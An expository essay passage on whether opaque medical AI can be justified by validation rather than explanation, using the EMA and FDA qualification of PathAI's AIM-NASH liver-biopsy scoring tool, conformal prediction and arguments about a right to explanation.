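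In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks medicine is right to accept such gaps, because theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, and a good trial can show that a treatment works even if the theory behind it is mistaken. Where causes are poorly understood, he sees no justification for choosing an interpretable model over a more accurate opaque one. He wants regulators to establish a model's accuracy for a specific task and to discourage other uses.

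Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma make a more general argument in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people can justifiably believe an output if the process behind it is reliable. They describe a reliable process as one that "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder). Evidence of reliability can come from formal testing, checks that results hold up under changed assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods can replace this evidence, since an explanation produced by a second algorithm raises the question of whether that algorithm is reliable. They also distinguish believing an output from acting on it. A doctor may have good reason to believe a diagnosis and still need to ask what the patient wants.

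Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion for practical reasons in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but the doctor has to guess which feature in that part mattered, and people tend to assume it was a sensible one. Ghassemi and colleagues would therefore rely on rigorous validation to protect patients, and keep explanation methods mainly as tools for developers and auditors. The experiment in which heat maps failed to protect clinicians from a biased model supports relying on validation instead. Explanation methods were still useful to researchers studying the COVID-19 networks, because saliency maps gave them a lead they could test.

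### How far the drug analogy goes

One objection to London is that a drug is a fixed substance, tested in the kind of patients who will take it, while a model's inputs change. This is only partly right, because developers can lock a model, and some patients who take a drug are older, sicker or on more medicines than the trial participants. But regulators know more about how such changes affect drugs. Even when a drug's mechanism is unknown, they usually know its chemical composition, how the body absorbs and removes it, and what high doses did to animals. This helps them predict, for example, that poor kidney function will raise the drug's concentration. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a network will respond to a new scanner.

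The quality of the evidence also differs. A large drug trial usually assigns patients at random and measures what happens to them. Most of the public summaries of AI devices described only tests on existing data, which show whether a model's outputs match recorded answers. A developer that relies on London's analogy should be prepared to run a trial in which some patients receive care guided by the model and others do not.

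Such a trial could have exposed the pneumonia model's error about asthma, because patients sent home on its advice would have fared worse than those treated as usual, and some might have died. Researchers found the problem without putting anyone at risk by reading the asthma rule in an interpretable model. Randomised trials can therefore replace some of the information that interpretability provides, but sometimes at much greater risk to patients.

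A test also provides little evidence about kinds of cases it did not include. If a model makes no dangerous errors in 1,500 randomly chosen cases, the true rate in that population could still be about 0.2%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The test provides no upper limit for a different population. This is a problem for Durán and Jongsma too, because a process can be reliable for liver biopsies in general and unreliable for faded slides from one laboratory. Deciding which description fits the next slide takes some knowledge of what affects the model.

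### AIM-NASH, a tool for scoring liver biopsies

Two regulators have accepted an opaque model, AIM-NASH, largely because of its test results. Made by the American company PathAI, it scores biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Pathologists grade four features: fat (0 to 3), inflammation in the liver's lobules (0 to 3), swelling of liver cells, or "ballooning" (0 to 2), and scarring, or fibrosis (0 to 4). These scores determine who can join a trial and often whether the drug is judged to have worked. Experts often disagree about the scores, which makes a drug's effect harder to detect.

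EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the tool for a specific context of use, which is helping a single central pathologist score biopsies for enrolment in phase 2 and 3 trials and for their primary or secondary outcomes. The pathologist must check that the sample is usable, look for other abnormalities, and accept or reject each score. The slide images must come from one scanner model, the Aperio AT2.

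In December 2025 the FDA also qualified AIM-NASH, which it describes as the first AI drug development tool it has qualified (FDA, 2025). PathAI (2025) says that companies can now cite AIM-NASH in drug applications without having the FDA review the tool again. Neither agency has qualified it for diagnosing patients in ordinary care.

PathAI had originally asked for more. Its 2020 letter of intent to the FDA, *Machine-Learning based Model for NAFLD Activity Score (NAS) and Fibrosis Scores*, proposed the measurement as a surrogate endpoint and listed fully automated analysis, free of human error, among the benefits. PathAI wrote that people can understand such algorithms by knowing their internal structure and how inputs relate to outputs. But an early version of the image network had over 20 layers and 8 million parameters, so knowing its structure would not explain why it gave a particular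 score. PathAI planned to limit the risk of wrong results by testing the tool.

### What the studies measured

AIM-NASH first uses deep networks to label each pixel of a slide, for example as fat or pathological scarring. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. Graph networks then turn the pattern of labels into scores. They were trained on scores from ten pathologists, and estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low so that the finished tool could exclude it from its scores.

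The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each biopsy, with a third to break ties, and their consensus served as the right answer. At least three other pathologists read each case without AI. One of six further pathologists scored it with the tool's help. In the results that EMA assessed, PathAI compared the readings using weighted kappa:

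κ = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how closely two sets of scores agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and a disagreement of two grades counts twice as much as a disagreement of one. If two sets of fibrosis scores differ by 0.4 stages on average and chance alone would produce a difference of 1.0, kappa is 0.6. PathAI had to show that kappa with the tool was no more than 0.1 below kappa for pathologists working alone.

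| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone | Gain with AIM-NASH help (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The tool clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists agree least, and made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis. These figures measure agreement with experts, who can all make the same mistake. They also compare the tool with individual pathologists, although in a trial it would replace a panel, so the EMA considered agreement with the consensus more relevant. PathAI therefore ran an extra analysis comparing assisted readings with a second panel, assembled from the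 individual readings. Assisted readings did slightly worse than this panel but stayed within the margin.

The results are weaker for mild disease. Only 0.9% of the biopsies had no fibrosis and 0.8% had no inflammation. When pathologists separated fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the rest, their kappa was 0.042 lower with the tool than without it, and the confidence interval for the difference extended to −0.129, beyond the permitted margin. With the tool, pathologists were better at recognising stages 2 and 3, which many trials require, but worse at excluding patients who did not have them. All the validation data came from the United States, so the EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future study.

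A separate study shows how much a locked model's output can depend on its inputs. When PathAI ran the tool five times, the scores agreed perfectly. When technicians rescanned the same slides on the same scanner on three different days, the scores agreed 93–96% of the time, depending on the feature. When three sites each used their own Aperio AT2, agreement fell to 85–91%, and only agreement on ballooning was significantly above the 85% target. Pathologists agreed with one another on only 45–70% of cases, but the drop across sites still gives regulators a good reason to limit the tool to the scanner it was tested on.

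### What the pathologist adds

Both agencies emphasise that a person remains in charge. The FDA describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation. Yet the pathologist's review barely changed the tool's agreement with the consensus, raising kappa by 0.017 for fibrosis and by 0.003 or less for the other features.

The workflow partly explains this. A pathologist who would have given a score one point higher or lower still accepts the tool's score. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is at least two points. PathAI designed the rule to keep pathologists' individual habits from bringing back the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove. Disagreements of one point occurred in 15–22% of cases, and larger ones in fewer than 2%.

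However, a one-point difference in a score can decide whether a drug appears to work. Under the draft FDA guidance on MASH trials that PathAI cites, a patient can count as a responder if fibrosis improves by one stage and the other scores do not worsen. The pathologist therefore guards well against torn tissue, bad staining and gross errors, but poorly against a systematic one-point error. High agreement between assisted pathologists does not rule out such an error, because they may all have accepted the same wrong score. EMA advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between the tool's scores and the human scores on rejected slides. Comparing the two on a random sample of accepted slides would be a better test for one-point errors.

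### Did explanations carry any weight?

AIM-NASH can display coloured overlays showing where it has labelled each feature. The scoring networks take these labels as input, so an overlay shows part of the computation, unlike a heat map added after training. The labels resemble the readable stage of a concept bottleneck network. A pathologist can see which cells the tool labelled as ballooned, but not why it labelled them that way or exactly how the pattern led to a score of 2.

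PathAI asked three pathologists to judge the overlays on 160 small areas of tissue for each feature. An overlay passed if the lower confidence limit for the share of areas in which it identified the feature correctly exceeded 85%. The ballooning overlay was correct in 87% of areas but failed because its lower limit was 83.3%. Most of the shortfall came from one pathologist, who counted some cells as ballooned that neither the other two nor the model did. The overlays for the other three features passed, and all four overlays passed on a separate measure of false alarms.

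EMA qualified the tool although it acknowledged that the study had formally failed. It expected the problem to have little influence, because a pathologist also reads the slide. The pathologists had mixed opinions of the overlays, which they could switch off. They rated them useful or very useful in about 35% of cases for fat and fibrosis and 44% for ballooning, and were neutral in 40–50%.

The overlays were therefore a convenience for the pathologist and had little effect on the decision. In its overall conclusion, the EMA cited the tool's development and its performance against manual reading. The FDA based its qualification on validation studies that compared assisted readings with expert consensus. Validation did take the place of explanation here, but within a narrow context of use, with a readable intermediate step and a human reader.

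### When the tool changes a trial's result

A tool's general agreement with experts is less helpful when the two reach different results about a drug. PathAI applied the algorithm, without a pathologist, to several completed trials. In a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the drug's effect was statistically significant with the tool's scores but not with the original ones. In a trial of semaglutide, higher doses showed a clearer advantage over lower ones with the tool's scores, but the lower doses looked less effective than they had with the original scores. Because the changes went in both directions, EMA saw no sign of systematic bias.

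In a later case with higher stakes, the phase 2 trial WAYFIND tested semaglutide combined with two other drugs in patients with cirrhosis caused by MASH. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the combination missed its primary endpoint for fibrosis when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand but met it with AIM-NASH. The company concludes that the trial would have succeeded if AIM-NASH had been the planned scoring method.

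That may be true, since noisy scoring can hide a real effect. But a significant result does not show that the new scores are more accurate. Suppose that 20% of patients truly improve in both the drug and placebo groups, and that the drug also removes fat from the liver. If the network wrongly scores the change in fat as reduced scarring in 15% of the patients who did not improve, the drug group's response rate rises from 20% to 32%. Nothing in the published results shows that this happened in WAYFIND. Ruling it out would require evidence that the tool measures fibrosis equally well in treated and untreated livers, and eventually evidence that patients with better scores have less liver failure. An overlay could show which tissue had changed category between the two biopsies, so researchers would know where to look.

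### After qualification

The EMA's approval applies only to the locked version. Any company that uses the tool in a drug application must document every change made since that version, including small ones that could add up. Major changes may require a new qualification. PathAI plans to track how often pathologists disagree with the tool and to collect more cases of mild disease. The EMA describes managing such changes and the loss of accuracy from data drift as a scientific challenge that nobody has satisfactorily resolved. London's view depends on such work, because a trial supports continued use only while conditions remain similar to those in the trial.

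### Conformal prediction

A developer can also justify individual outputs statistically without explaining them. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. It works with any model, however opaque, and needs only calibration cases with known answers that the model wasn't trained on.

Suppose a network gives each of the five fibrosis stages a probability, and its developer will accept a 10% error rate. The developer has 99 calibration slides and takes these steps:

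1. For each slide, compute a score that measures how wrong the network was. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct stage.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the cut-off the score in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90.
4. For a new slide, include every stage whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every stage with a probability of at least 0.15. A slide with probabilities of 0.80 for stage 2 and 0.12 for stage 3 gets the set {2}. A slide with 0.45 for stage 2, 0.40 for stage 3 and 0.10 for stage 1 gets {2, 3}. In a trial, a pathologist could examine every slide whose set contained more than one stage.

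If the new slide is like the calibration slides and there are no ties, its score for the correct stage is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the set includes the correct stage. This guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces larger sets, which are less useful.

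The assumption, called exchangeability, is that the order of the 100 slides carries no information, as when all of them are a random sample from one population. If a new scanner makes the network give the correct stage a probability below 0.15 on 30% of slides, the sets will contain the correct stage only 70% of the time. The software will still report 90%, and the sets may be no larger than before. Slides taken after treatment could cause the same problem if all the calibration slides were taken before treatment. Statisticians can reweight the calibration cases when they know how the mix of patients has changed, but they cannot correct for a change nobody has noticed.

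Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average, and the sets could be right much less often for a small group, such as patients with a metal implant. A developer can calibrate separately for each group, but only if it has identified the group and has enough cases from it. The average also varies with the slides used for calibration, typically by about three percentage points with 99 slides and one point with 999. A 1% error target requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a 0.1% target at least 999.

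Errors in the known answers also carry over into conformal prediction. With liver biopsies, the set would contain the stage chosen by a panel of experts, who may be wrong. If a network relied on a shortcut, the guarantee would hold as long as the shortcut worked. The method therefore provides a precise form of the reliability that Durán and Jongsma want, and like theirs, it depends on the cases tested.

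### What people are owed

Some arguments for explanation do not concern accuracy. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral claim to know how institutions make important decisions about them. Without this knowledge, they cannot adapt their plans to the rules or challenge mistakes and unfair treatment. She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". A lower error rate does not satisfy it, because people whose cases are decided wrongly still need a way to find out.

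A patient might be turned away from a MASH trial because AIM-NASH scored their fibrosis as stage 1. The trial's staff can tell the patient that the trial accepts only stages 2 and 3, that a pathologist reviewed the score, and how often the tool gets this distinction wrong. They can also offer a second reading. The patient could then contest the result without anyone tracing the network's computation. A SHAP plot would be less useful to the patient, and one that misrepresented how the network reached its score could lead them to challenge the wrong thing.

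Part of Vredenburgh's demand remains unmet. A pathologist who assigns stage 1 can point to the scarring and say why it does not amount to stage 2, and the patient's own doctor can dispute that reason. AIM-NASH's overlay shows the scarring but gives no such reason. Pathologists' reasons have limits too, since experts looking at the same slide often disagree. London would recommend that a patient choose a more accurate score over one that came with reasons, and many patients would probably agree. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest when the person cannot get an independent second opinion.

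Regulators also owe drug companies and the public reasons for their decisions. The EMA gave its reasons for accepting AIM-NASH in a 71-page opinion that sets out the evidence, the failed overlay study and the doubts about mild disease. Outsiders can examine and dispute that reasoning even though nobody can fully explain how the network scores a slide.
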